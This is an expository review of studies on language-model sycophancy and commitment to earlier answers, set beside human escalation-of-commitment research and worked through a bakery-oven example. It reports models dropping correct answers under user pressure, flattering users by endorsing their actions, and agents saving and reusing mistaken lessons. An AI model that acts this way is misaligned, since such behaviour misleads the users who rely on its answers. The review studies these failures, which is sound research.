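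The version without the sentence measures how firmly a model holds an answer when nobody objects. Suppose a model calls an action wrong in 15 of 20 fresh attempts, and the researchers put its rarer verdict, "acceptable", in the model's turn. If the model ignored that verdict, it would say "wrong" 75% of the time when asked again. Models given only the verdict switched at 53% of the rate expected from fresh answers, or about 40% of the time in this example. When the verdict came with a paragraph of reasons, they switched at 37% to 40% of that rate, or a little under 30% of the time here.

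When a user disagreed, the same reasons reduced the effect of the user's opinion by only 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with a bare verdict. Filler text of the same length, with claims of careful thought but no argument, produced much of the same reduction. Most of the benefit therefore came from the length and form of the text rather than from the argument.

### When reasoning corrects the first answer

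Reasoning is more useful when the model works through the problem again, or does so before committing to an answer, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 did in the snowballing experiments when told to think step by step. Huang and Zhang checked whether models recalculated after an objection. They used arithmetic problems in which two counters change over many rounds and the model must say whether one ends above a threshold. They counted a reply as recalculating if it contained at least three intermediate values.

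Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalculated in 15% of replies when the user said nothing more. Under four of the six polite objections, that share rose to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84.6% of the recalculated replies ended on the correct side. As a result, an opposing opinion overturned its wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than its right ones.

Haiku 4.5 did the opposite, giving up right answers more often than wrong ones by 16.5 points. When it did not visibly recalculate, it adopted the user's opinion in 98% of its replies. If the two models changed their answers equally often, they would look equally sycophantic in a simple count of changed answers, even though an objection makes one more accurate and the other less.

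Written working can also make a model less likely to abandon a wrong answer when challenged. For 21 problems, Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's answer with their own text. When that text contained only the correct result, objections raised the rate at which the model abandoned it by 17 to 32 points. When it contained the full correct working, the increase was 4 to 6 points. Working with an error in one round also reduced the effect of a bare challenge to the wrong answer, by 29 or 41 points depending on the wording. The effect for correct answers was no longer clear on a new set of problems, so it may occur only in some conditions.

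### Challenges to correct answers about the climate

According to *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN news story on the UNESCO report carried by Global Issues, the researchers challenged the 15 models' correct answers, first with simple disagreement and then with claims of expertise and invented evidence. Every model abandoned correct answers, and the researchers could push some of them into denying that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change. Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

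Roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. That figure counts only answers that changed, so it isn't the rate at which models gave in to objections. If a model starts with 90 right answers out of 100 and loses 33 of them, it loses about 26 at the first objection and seven under later pressure, and keeps 57. By the time the researchers used invented evidence, the answers that were easiest to change had already changed, so the early losses don't prove that such evidence is weak.

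Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, attributes the changed answers to a tendency to match the user's preferences rather than the facts. But the researchers challenged only correct answers, so every change counted as a failure. A model like Sonnet 4.6, which often rechecks its work when someone objects, would get no credit for the wrong answers it would have corrected.

A University of Arizona study tested how seven models respond when a user repeats false statements over a long conversation. University of Arizona News' *Study* reports that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics. Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again, so they didn't consistently keep either their first answer or the user's. The researchers call this reverberation.

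Four of the seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their errors when given a second chance. If the statement could only be true or false, this is less impressive, because a model that always reversed its answer would also correct every error. The study also ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the easiest to persuade, mostly because the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its sarcastic replies. All seven models are now old, so the ranking is of historical interest.

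A model can also give way without reversing its answer. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes false balance as the natural form of sycophantic retreat on questions of scientific consensus: the model presents a settled question as a two-sided debate. *SPINE* (2026), which uses 100 questions that each contain a false assumption, records a collapse only when a model asserts the falsehood unconditionally and in its own voice. A model that fell back on "experts disagree" would pass that test, although *SPINE* also rates the firmness of each reply on a separate scale. Because studies can define failure differently, their failure rates are hard to compare.

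### Persuasion, backfire and immunity

Weihong Qi and Kristina Lerman distinguish three responses to a challenge. A model is persuaded if it moves towards the opposing claim, backfires if it moves further away, and is immune if it stays put. In their experiment on health claims, four models rated each claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each model then wrote a claim contradicting its own position, and the researchers showed it that claim with a source and some evidence. On four-point scales, the source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial.

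Their measure, trust elasticity, is the number of points the model moves towards the opposing claim, divided by the product of the source level and the evidence level. A two-point move after a Reddit user cites a pilot study scores 2, and the same move after the World Health Organization cites a large trial scores 2/16, or 0.125. A model that moved one point in response to each of the 16 combinations of source and evidence would average about 0.27.

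On clearly false claims, the averages ranged from 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.26 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qi and Lerman describe all four models as immune to such claims, but Llama's average is about what it would be if the model moved one point every time. On claims that were reasonable but stated too absolutely, Llama averaged 0.73, equivalent to a move of nearly three points. Qi and Lerman found no consistent backfire for any kind of claim.

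Some of this movement is reasonable. A large trial reported by a health authority should make a model less sure of an absolute claim. *SWAY* (2026) tests for this sensitivity to evidence on 100 debatable questions. Under one form of prompt, Claude Sonnet reasoned step by step in a way meant to reduce sycophancy, and agreed with the suggested view 42% to 43% of the time. Supporting evidence raised agreement to 57% to 59%, and opposing evidence lowered it to 28% to 32%.

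How a user introduces a clearly false claim may also affect whether a model resists it. Researchers writing in Stuff (2026) had models produce true and false statements about films and books, then check them in a separate conversation. The researchers later brought up the false ones casually, with remarks such as "I really love the scene where". Models sometimes accepted statements they had earlier identified as false. Because the check took place in another conversation, the models had no earlier judgment in view to defend or abandon.

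### How one model can both hold on and give way

A model can be both attached to its own answer and sensitive to objections. Suppose, using invented numbers, that seeing its own answer triples the odds a model gives to that answer, and that a user's objection divides those odds by ten. In this example, neither one provides any real information about the question. The table shows the model's confidence in two of its answers.

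| | An answer it is sure of | An answer it is unsure of |
|---|---|---|
| Before it answers | 95% | 60% |
| With its answer visible | 98% | 82% |
| After the user objects | 85% | 31% |

The model is overconfident in both answers until someone objects. It then keeps the first and abandons the second, although the same two influences act in both cases. Seen alone, the first conversation might look like stubbornness and the second like sycophancy.

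Differences in confidence explain much of what Huang and Zhang observed. They estimated how sure each model was of its moral verdicts by asking for each verdict 21 times. An opposing opinion changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often when the 21 answers had been split than when they had all agreed. This result fits the Arizona study's finding about obscure topics.

Confidence is only part of the explanation, though. Even when Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict all 21 times, it changed that verdict about 17.5 percentage points more often if a user stated the opposite opinion. These unanimous verdicts were so common that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that users' opinions moved most.

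Another explanation is that models give too much weight to any contradiction, as Gemma did when opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. That advice came from another model, not the user, so a tendency to please the user does not obviously explain the overreaction. But training to agree with users could have produced a broader habit of deferring to the most recent speaker.

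If sycophancy were a single trait, the models that changed their answers after one kind of objection should also change them after others. Huang and Zhang compared objections in which the user stated the opposite opinion with objections in which the user questioned the answer without offering another. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of objection added to the rate of changed moral verdicts.

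| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, the rankings under these two kinds of objection were almost unrelated (an average correlation of −0.01). Rankings under different wordings of the same kind were similar, with correlations above 0.8. The two kinds were less distinct when the models had to answer yes or no, partly because pressure made them more likely to say "no" whatever the question. Claude Opus 5 did not give way to either kind.

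How much a user sways a model also depends on the subject. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash were among the models most affected by a user's moral opinion, yet they barely moved on arithmetic. Deferring only on moral questions could be sensible, since a user's opinion may be a reason to reconsider a close moral judgement but doesn't change the result of a calculation.

Sometimes a model that seems to give in to an objection is returning to its usual view. Huang and Zhang placed a model's less common verdict in its turn, then had the user give an opposing opinion. In nine of ten models, this moved the model back towards its more common verdict by 32.5 to 76.8 points, almost regardless of how they worded the user's sentence. A user who objects to a poor answer that the model rarely gives may therefore get a better one simply because the model answers again.

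No single explanation fits all of these results. Confidence best predicts which answers a model will give up, but models respond differently to the same wording, probably because they were trained differently. Sycophancy is a reasonable name for cases like Haiku 4.5's unexplained reversals in arithmetic, but not for Sonnet 4.6's reversals, which usually followed a correct calculation.

### Do people dig in when challenged?

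Despite their reputation, people don't usually seem to harden their views when someone contradicts them. The stock analysts whose forecasts moved further out of line after disappointing results are one exception. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a backfire effect, in which some conservatives became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. But when Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, they found no backfire, and corrections generally moved people towards the facts.

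The better-supported finding about humans is that they treat evidence unequally. Participants in Schultze and colleagues' study gave more weight to information that favoured their earlier choice, whereas the models Kumaran and colleagues tested overreacted mainly to advice that contradicted their answer. The comparison is loose because the people were judging facts about an investment, while the models were told another model's answer and how often that model was right.

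Most of the experiments on models could not have detected backfire, because they counted changed answers and so could not distinguish a model that merely kept its answer from one that became surer of it. Qi and Lerman's seven-point scale can distinguish the two, unless the model already strongly disagrees with a claim and so can't move further from it on the scale.

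## What should we expect of assistants in long conversations?

An assistant that makes a wrong assumption early in a long conversation will often still be using it at the end, even after receiving the correct information. In simulations published in 2025, 15 models scored 39% lower on average when users revealed a task over several turns than when they gave it all at once, and newer models still lose accuracy this way. Only part of that loss looks like commitment to an earlier answer. The mechanisms that could make a model stick to its earlier answers lead to five predictions about that part of the loss, some with much better evidence than others.

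### A conversation of forty turns

Suppose a bakery owner spends forty turns planning a second oven with an assistant, where a turn is one message and its reply. At turn 5 the assistant assumes the building has three-phase power, the heavier electricity supply that large commercial ovens often need, and the owner doesn't notice. The assistant recommends a $9,000 electric oven, and by turn 29 it has drawn up a floor plan, a baking schedule and a loan application based on that oven.

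At turn 30, the assistant gets evidence that the building has only an ordinary single-phase supply, which would cost $8,000 to upgrade. A gas oven of the same size costs $11,000 and needs no upgrade. Keeping the electric oven would now cost $17,000, so the assistant should drop it. Recommending the upgrade to save the original plan would be escalation. A less obvious failure would be to acknowledge the problem but leave the electric oven in the loan application.

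The evidence could be one line in a lease that the owner uploads for another reason, a result from the assistant's search of the power company's records, or a message from the owner saying what the electrician found. The assistant asked for the search result, so it will probably read it closely. The owner's message is an objection, and models often give way to objections. Nobody has pointed out the line in the lease, so the assistant may miss it. We expect the most corrections after the owner's message and the fewest after the lease, but that difference wouldn't measure commitment. To measure it, a researcher would have to give the same lease to an assistant whose context says someone else planned the oven.

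### How much accuracy models lose over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split the complete instructions for each of 600 tasks into short pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one task, the first message asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he needs 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. For comparison, the models also received the original instruction in one message, or all the pieces in one list. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations across six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents.

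Models did almost as well with the list as with the original instruction, so splitting the tasks lost little information. The 39% drop appeared when models received the pieces one at a time. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. The models mainly became less consistent. The gap between the best and worst runs of the same task more than doubled, while scores in the best runs fell by 16%.

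On code and maths, models averaged 30.9 out of 100 if they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 if they waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suggest that early answers contain guesses that conflict with what the user says later. Models also tended to add to their earlier attempts, so their final answers were 20% to 300% longer than when the whole task was given in one message. But the researchers didn't control when a model first answered. Some tasks may both lead models to answer early and be harder to solve when given in pieces, so the comparison doesn't prove that early answers caused the low scores.

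In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop in performance to models misreading what users want. For example, a user who asks when Jay will be ready, without giving any other details, may expect the model to ask a question back. A model that guesses instead has misread the request before it has given any answer to defend.

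In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks on five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-4o lost 19.3. The researchers then replayed the conversations with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, but on tasks with a right or wrong answer, 50.9% of the failures became successes and 14.7% of the successes became failures. Replacing the replies helped most on tasks that involved calling software functions (+22.3 points). It hurt on coding tasks (−13.3), probably because the earlier code was often worth keeping.

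The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had failed on tasks the model could do in a single message. Among conversations whose task had a right or wrong answer, changing one reply produced a success in 48.4%. That figure probably overstates how often a single bad reply ruins a conversation, because they tried about six replies per conversation and needed only one to work. Also, when they repeated 60 of the strongest changes, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

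### Separating commitment from forgetting and loss of quality

If the bakery assistant still recommends the electric oven at turn 40, it may have lost track of the lease or may reason less well with so much text in its context, and neither would be commitment. Laban and colleagues tested for forgetting by repeating all the pieces in a final message. The table shows average scores on four of their tasks.

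| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces spread over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Spread over several turns, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the information in the final message recovered about half of the loss. That message then contained everything the model needed, so the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points probably came from the earlier conversation, which was still in the context. The position of information also matters. When models summarised documents that arrived over eight turns, 20% of their citations were to documents from the last turn and 8% were to documents from turn 2. A lease that arrives at turn 30 of 40 is in the part of a conversation that models tend to neglect.

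Length alone doesn't explain the rest. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, the largest models were almost perfect after 100 turns if the history contained no errors, so earlier errors hurt them more than length did. Li and colleagues also replaced replies with filler of the same length in 264 conversations. This raised scores by 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 when they used the single word "Acknowledged".

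In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 continue 150 real chatbot conversations and found that material from earlier replies misled it in 14.3% of turns. In one example, a user asked for code that used one method of mapping data, then told the model to switch to another, but the model kept a setting that belonged to the first method. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 of the problems they retested disappeared. This is not very surprising, because a model can't carry over a setting that is no longer in its context.

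In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), a small Qwen model both forgot records and persisted in an error on the same task, which was to number 400 records and flag repeats. In the second half, it missed 20 of 80 repeats when the original was 150 records back, but only 4 of 100 when it was 5 or 40 back. The model made no numbering errors over 8,000 steps, but when Serval added 10 to one of its numbers, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Adding one to the last number is the obvious way to count, so the model wasn't defending a position. A reminder of the correct number before each message fixed the count within two steps.

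Ruling out forgetting and conversation length is not enough to isolate commitment, because replacing a model's reply with filler removes the information in it as well as the model's stated position. None of these experiments ran the better test, which would keep the words and change only whom they are attributed to.

### An unchallenged error should become harder to correct

We should expect the bakery assistant to give up its assumption of three-phase power more easily at turn 6 than at turn 30. By turn 30 the context contains many passages that rely on the assumption, and a model that treats its own output as evidence may count each of them as support for it.

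Suppose the assistant is 60% sure at turn 5. It treats each later passage as favouring three-phase power by 1.5 to 1, while the lease favours a single-phase supply by 10 to 1.

| When the lease arrives | Confidence in three-phase power before reading it | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after turn 5 | 60% | 13% |
| After three passages built on the assumption | 84% | 34% |
| After six such passages | 94% | 63% |

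After six passages the assistant still believes the assumption, although the lease is as informative as before. A rational reasoner would end at 13% in every case, because a floor plan for an electric oven is not evidence about the wiring.

People also find late corrections harder. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff's work on how people repair misunderstandings. When a reply shows that the listener has misunderstood, the first speaker's next turn is usually the last easy chance to say so, before other things depend on the mistake.

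The evidence on models is mixed. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that agents (models that carry out tasks in a series of actions) imitated their own earlier responses more when the context was longer, even if the situation was otherwise identical. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, traced most errors in multi-turn conversations, over 70% to 90%, to the model's earlier replies, although they relied on GPT-4o to identify the causes. Li and colleagues, however, found almost no correlation (−0.005) between a reply's age and whether replacing it helped. If errors became steadily more entrenched, replacing older replies should have helped more. But those conversations averaged only about seven turns, which may be too few for much entrenchment to develop.

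Researchers could test the prediction by running two versions of the bakery conversation. Turns 6 to 29 would be about the oven in one version and about staff uniforms and opening hours in the other, at the same length. The lease would appear at turn 30 in both. If the assistant accepted that the supply was single-phase equally often in both versions, the prediction would be wrong. The researchers should score the revised plan separately, since the oven version leaves more to revise.

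### Attachment should depend on who the context says made the choice

If an assistant that worked on the oven plan for hours and a second copy of the model that has just received the transcript have identical contexts, their possible replies have identical probabilities. So the effort actually spent can't affect the replies of a model that keeps nothing outside its context. The claim that attribution matters can be tested. If it is true, the assistant should keep the electric oven more often when the plan is in its own turns than when the context says that a consultant wrote it.

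Personal responsibility is the human parallel. People usually know which decisions were theirs, although choice blindness shows that they can be misled.

In short question-and-answer tasks, Kumaran and colleagues found that a model was no longer reluctant to change its answer when the answer was attributed to another model. Two studies of memory suggest that labels matter less in long tasks. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) tested agents on 231 long tasks with notes that conflicted with what they had to do. The notes did as much damage at the bottom of the page the agent was reading as in its instructions. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) labeled the records in an agent's memory by source, which changed nothing unless the labels also indicated which records were true. Neither study compared an assistant's own turns with someone else's, so they don't refute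 the prediction, but it may not extend to stored notes.

A good test would vary who made the plan and how much money had been spent. Half the conversations would attribute the electric oven to the assistant and half to a consultant. Within each half, the owner would have paid either nothing or a non-refundable $2,000 deposit. Even after the deposit, the electric oven would cost another $15,000, compared with $11,000 for gas. If the assistant recommended the upgrade equally often no matter who had planned the oven, the prediction would fail. If it responded only to the deposit, it would probably be imitating how people write about sunk costs.

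### A fresh session should help unless the notes keep the conclusion

A new session starts without the floor plan, the schedule or the original assumption. The closest human parallel is handing a project to a successor, who didn't make the first choice but may inherit the files. The assistant should therefore reconsider the oven if the owner starts a new session and gives it only the facts about the building.

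Starting a new chat helps only with errors that came from the conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 cases in which a small Qwen model had given a wrong answer to a trivia question and repeated it when asked again. A new chat corrected none of them, while telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. The errors evidently came from the model's weights. An assistant's assumption that a commercial kitchen has three-phase power could be the same kind of error if most of the commercial kitchens in its training data have it.

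Saved notes can also bring an error back. A summary might read "three-phase supply, electric oven chosen" and leave out that nobody had checked the supply. The next session would start from what looks like a fact, with no reasoning to examine. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a similar change in a note about permissions, where "go ahead, no need to check with me" becomes a general rule against asking for confirmation.

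In another example, from *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), an agent tries to pay for a change to a reservation with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. It wrongly attributes the failure to the order of its steps and saves advice for future tasks to reorder them and try again. Mistaken lessons like this may be common. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) examined a system that saved lessons from each task and labelled them as successes or failures. On shopping tasks, 52.9% of the "success" lessons from a Gemini model and 59.5% of those from a GPT model came from failed attempts.

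The damage can be hard to spot because the final answer cites a record. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant that has saved a photograph of a wallflower under the name "frangipani". When later asked for photographs of frangipani, it cites its own record and returns the wrong picture. They traced 394 failures of one system to their source and found that 62% began when the system wrote, updated or retrieved its records. In the rest, the model had the right records but still answered incorrectly.

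False records can also multiply when an agent keeps saving answers based on them. Chen, Chen and colleagues simulated this with a store from which nothing is ever deleted. Most runs ended with the false records either nearly gone or dominant. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were dominant at the end of all 20 runs. When every record the models retrieved was false, they copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least about, but 41% of the time for those they knew best.

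The bakery owner could test the effect of notes by opening three new sessions and uploading the lease to each. The first would have no notes, the second a note that the building has three-phase power, and the third a note that the assistant had assumed this without checking. The prediction fails if the assistant corrects the plan as often in the second session as in the other two.

### An objection should often change the stated answer, if not the whole plan

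If the owner reports the electrician's finding at turn 30, the assistant will probably agree at once, since models give a lot of weight to opposing opinions. For the same reason, it could accept a mistaken objection to a correct plan. But in a long conversation, the assistant also has to find and change everything that depended on the old assumption.

Models often fail at this second step. In one of Chen, Zhang and colleagues' set-ups, the user gave some wrong values and then corrected them one by one, but the models still tended to stay close to their earlier reasoning. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested ten models in conversations where someone proposed a change to the requirements. When the user accepted the change, the old requirement appeared in 31.0% of the resulting errors, and when the user rejected it, the rejected proposal appeared in 59.6% of the resulting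 errors.

Commitment doesn't easily explain the higher figure, because the rejected proposal had never been part of the plan. The researchers describe the pattern as confusing what was mentioned with what is in effect. A bakery assistant with this problem might include the electric oven in its final plan merely because it had come up so often in the conversation.

People can accept a correction and still rely on the false information when they reason about something else, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports the same effect in agents with memory, whose answers can be affected by an outdated entry even when they recognise the newer one. Users might therefore get better results by naming both the mistake and everything it affects. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but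 can often fix an error once they know where it is.

A test should score the assistant's next reply and its final plan separately. The prediction would be wrong if the assistant rarely accepted the owner's correction at turn 30. It would be too pessimistic about long conversations if the assistant nearly always accepted the correction and also revised the floor plan and loan application.

### When the user and the assistant agree

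Now suppose the owner said at turn 12 that the electric oven was perfect. Both its own recommendation and its tendency to please the user would incline the assistant towards keeping the oven. An adviser whose client loves a plan is in a similar position, as is a manager whose colleagues admire persistence.

No experiment described so far has combined these two influences, but the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested overreacted mainly to opposing advice. If they respond to users' opinions the same way, the owner's enthusiasm may add little to the assistant's confidence. It may matter mainly because an enthusiastic owner doesn't raise the objection that would have changed the assistant's mind.

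A user's preference can still outweigh evidence included in the model's own response. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench*, an agent writes that an option called Boreal has better numbers, then recommends Atlas because of information about the user stored in its memory.

The test requires four versions of the conversation, in which either the assistant or a consultant proposes the electric oven and the owner is either delighted or neutral. If both the source of the proposal and the owner's reaction matter, the assistant should be least likely to drop the oven after reading the lease when it proposed the oven itself and the owner was delighted. The prediction would fail if the owner's reaction made no difference.

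### Do assistants make users more or less committed?

The owner can escalate too, particularly after paying a deposit. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, in which an assistant reduced this kind of error. The 3,793 participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and that a library had then offered them a better room for free. Half imagined they had already paid the hotel a non-refundable $300. The other half imagined they had paid a $30 deposit and owed the rest on the day.

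Without an assistant, the larger payment raised the share of people who kept the hotel by 29 percentage points. Among people who had to consult an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised the share by 16 points. The assistant usually pointed out that the library was better whatever they had spent. The reduction was not statistically reliable when people could choose whether to consult the assistant, or when the assistant only encouraged them to reflect.

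The trial has two weaknesses. Only 70% of the people who had to consult the assistant finished, compared with 94% of those without one, and the people who dropped out may have been the least interested in advice. The scenario also doesn't isolate sunk costs. People who had paid in full could use the hotel at no further cost, while the others still owed $270, so a slight preference for the hotel was a good reason to keep it only if it was already paid for.

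The benefit didn't last, either. Later in the session, BIT removed the assistant and asked people whether they would go to a badly reviewed film, with or without a ticket they had already paid for. Those who had received advice about the hotel did no better than those who hadn't.

Gemini had not helped book the hotel and had been shown no enthusiasm for it. Assistants may be less helpful when users describe something they have already done and hope for approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering replies as better.

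These conflicts didn't involve a failing investment, so the study shows only that an assistant can strengthen a person's commitment to past conduct. A closer test would have people plan a purchase with an assistant, pay a real deposit and then receive bad news about the purchase. Some would continue with the same assistant, while others would discuss the news with a new one that had no access to the earlier conversation. If the first group went through with the purchase more often, the assistant's tendency to stand by its earlier advice would have influenced their decisions.

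## What helps people and models abandon a bad choice?

Of the remedies tested on people, a new decision-maker and a stopping rule set in advance have the best support, but neither works reliably. A well-known finding about accountability did not replicate. For a language model, the closest thing to a new decision-maker is a fresh session. In one experiment, reviewing a model's work in a fresh session worked better than a second review in the same session, but not reliably better than a single review. Remedies also help test explanations of escalation. For example, if people escalate to justify themselves, they should stop when they have nothing to justify.

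### Making people accountable for how they decide

In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared six ways of getting people to invest less in a failing choice. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, summarises the results.

| Technique | What it involved | Investment after bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough weighing | Listing the pros and cons of each option first | No reduction |
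| Minimum targets | Setting target levels that would lead to a change of policy if missed | Lower |
| Threat reduction | Easing people's worries about justifying themselves | Lower |
| Test of ability | Saying that decisions are a reliable sign of ability | No reduction |
| Process accountability | Saying that others will judge how well people decide | Lower |
| Outcome accountability | Saying that others will judge how the first investment turns out | Higher |

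The opposite effects of the two kinds of accountability fit the self-justification account well. A manager has a reason to defend her first investment if her superiors judge her on it, but she can earn credit for stopping if they judge her on her method.

FORRT's record for the 1992 paper *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and counts it as failed. The researchers kept as close as possible to the original materials and procedure, and found no effect of either kind of accountability. A second experiment with stronger instructions and more participants also found no effect. They tested only accountability, so minimum targets and threat reduction may still work. But one of the neatest pieces of evidence for the self-justification account has failed to replicate.

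### Deciding in advance when to stop

A company that needs another 2 million to finish a product worth 3 million should continue only if the chance of success is above two thirds. Its managers could agree at the start to stop if a trial puts the chance below that. They would then have less need to interpret bad news later. Schultze and colleagues found that people responsible for the original decision gave too much weight to favourable information when interpreting later results.

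*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding and colleagues, 1997) tested this idea and four others on senior executives managing failing new products. Neither better information nor a stopping rule that the executives set for themselves at launch did much to reduce their commitment. Bringing in a new decision-maker worked best, followed closely by a predetermined rule. None of the five remedies removed the bias completely.

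The weak result for self-set rules is hard to reconcile with Simonson and Staw's finding, since their participants also set their own minimum targets and invested less. An executive who believes in a product may choose a target it will almost certainly meet, or later find a reason to ignore the rule. Both are harder to do when someone else has set the rule.

Pala and colleagues tried to help people interpret bad news. Their students supported a discount strategy for a supermarket chain, learned that it was going badly and could then invest up to €1 million more. Students with no aid invested an average of €624,000, compared with €489,000 for those given a list of important business factors and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how the factors affected one another. Only the diagram group invested reliably less than the group with no aid, and the diagram was not reliably better than the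 list. The results also cover only 116 of the 168 students. Every student had supported the strategy from the start, so the study can't rule out that the aids made people more cautious regardless of who had chosen the strategy.

A fixed rule can also be wrong. If the product's value rises from 3 million to 5 million and the odds of success are even, the company would gain half a million on average by continuing, but the old rule would still require it to stop.

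### Handing the decision to someone else

In 1987 Staw and Jerry Ross advised organisations to replace managers partway through a project, or to have different people make the first and later decisions. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) tested this advice on 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience. The employees read that their division had set aside $100,000 to win a sale and had spent $60,000, but that the client would probably buy from a competitor. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. Stopping would lose $60,000, while continuing would lose $80,000 on average.

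Half of the employees read that they had approved the spending themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had. Staw and Ross had also advised telling managers that a failed decision had been sensible at the time, so that they would feel less need to rescue it. Barton and colleagues therefore told half of each group that the decision showed good judgement, and told the other half that it showed poor judgement and could be seen as a disaster. The table shows how many chose to continue.

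| | Praise for the decision | Criticism of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Own decision | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Predecessor's decision | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Overall, 50% of the people responsible for the decision continued, compared with 45% of the successors. Changing the decision-maker helped only after praise. After criticism, successors continued more often than the people responsible, though the groups were so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

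Managers who had just heard that they made a disastrous decision were the least likely to continue. This is hard to reconcile with the self-justification account, because they should have had the most to justify. Praise seems to have encouraged people to continue, although on that account it should have made stopping easier. Barton and colleagues suggest that praise made further spending look less risky.

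Each person also named the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the remaining $40,000. The break-even chance is 40%, since a 60% chance of losing $100,000 is as bad on average as a certain loss of $60,000. People responsible for the decision named 29% on average after praise and 49% after criticism. Successors named 41% and 40%, so their average was almost exactly right after either kind of feedback. Perhaps the main advantage of successors is that praise and blame for someone else's decision don't affect them much. But individual answers varied widely, and nearly half of the successors had accepted the gamble at 20%.

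None of these employees had actually approved any spending, so the experiment may understate the effect of responsibility. More recent evidence is also inconclusive. *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022) reports no "evidence of temporal stability" in the first of its two experiments. Any benefit may well be temporary, because a successor who decides to reinvest is then responsible for that decision.

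### Successors who like the plan

A successor who would have made the same choice may escalate as much as the person who made it. In two experiments in *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009), people who inherited a course of action they preferred reinvested about as much as people who had chosen it.

Suppose that after bad news, 70% of managers who like a project would keep funding it, compared with 30% of those who don't. If 90% of the managers who choose such projects like them, 66% will continue. If they are replaced by managers who are evenly divided, 50% will continue. But a board that believes in the project will probably appoint someone who shares its view. If 90% of the replacements like the project, 66% will continue, the same as if the original managers had stayed.

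Successors may also take on a predecessor's commitment because they identify with the predecessor. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, gave 55 students a version of Staw's task in which someone else had made the first investment. Students who imagined that person's thoughts and feelings put more money into the failing division than students who tried to stay objective (d = 0.58, a moderate effect). In a second experiment, students who had imagined a day from a hiring manager's point of view gave more pay and holiday to a poorly performing employee the manager had hired.

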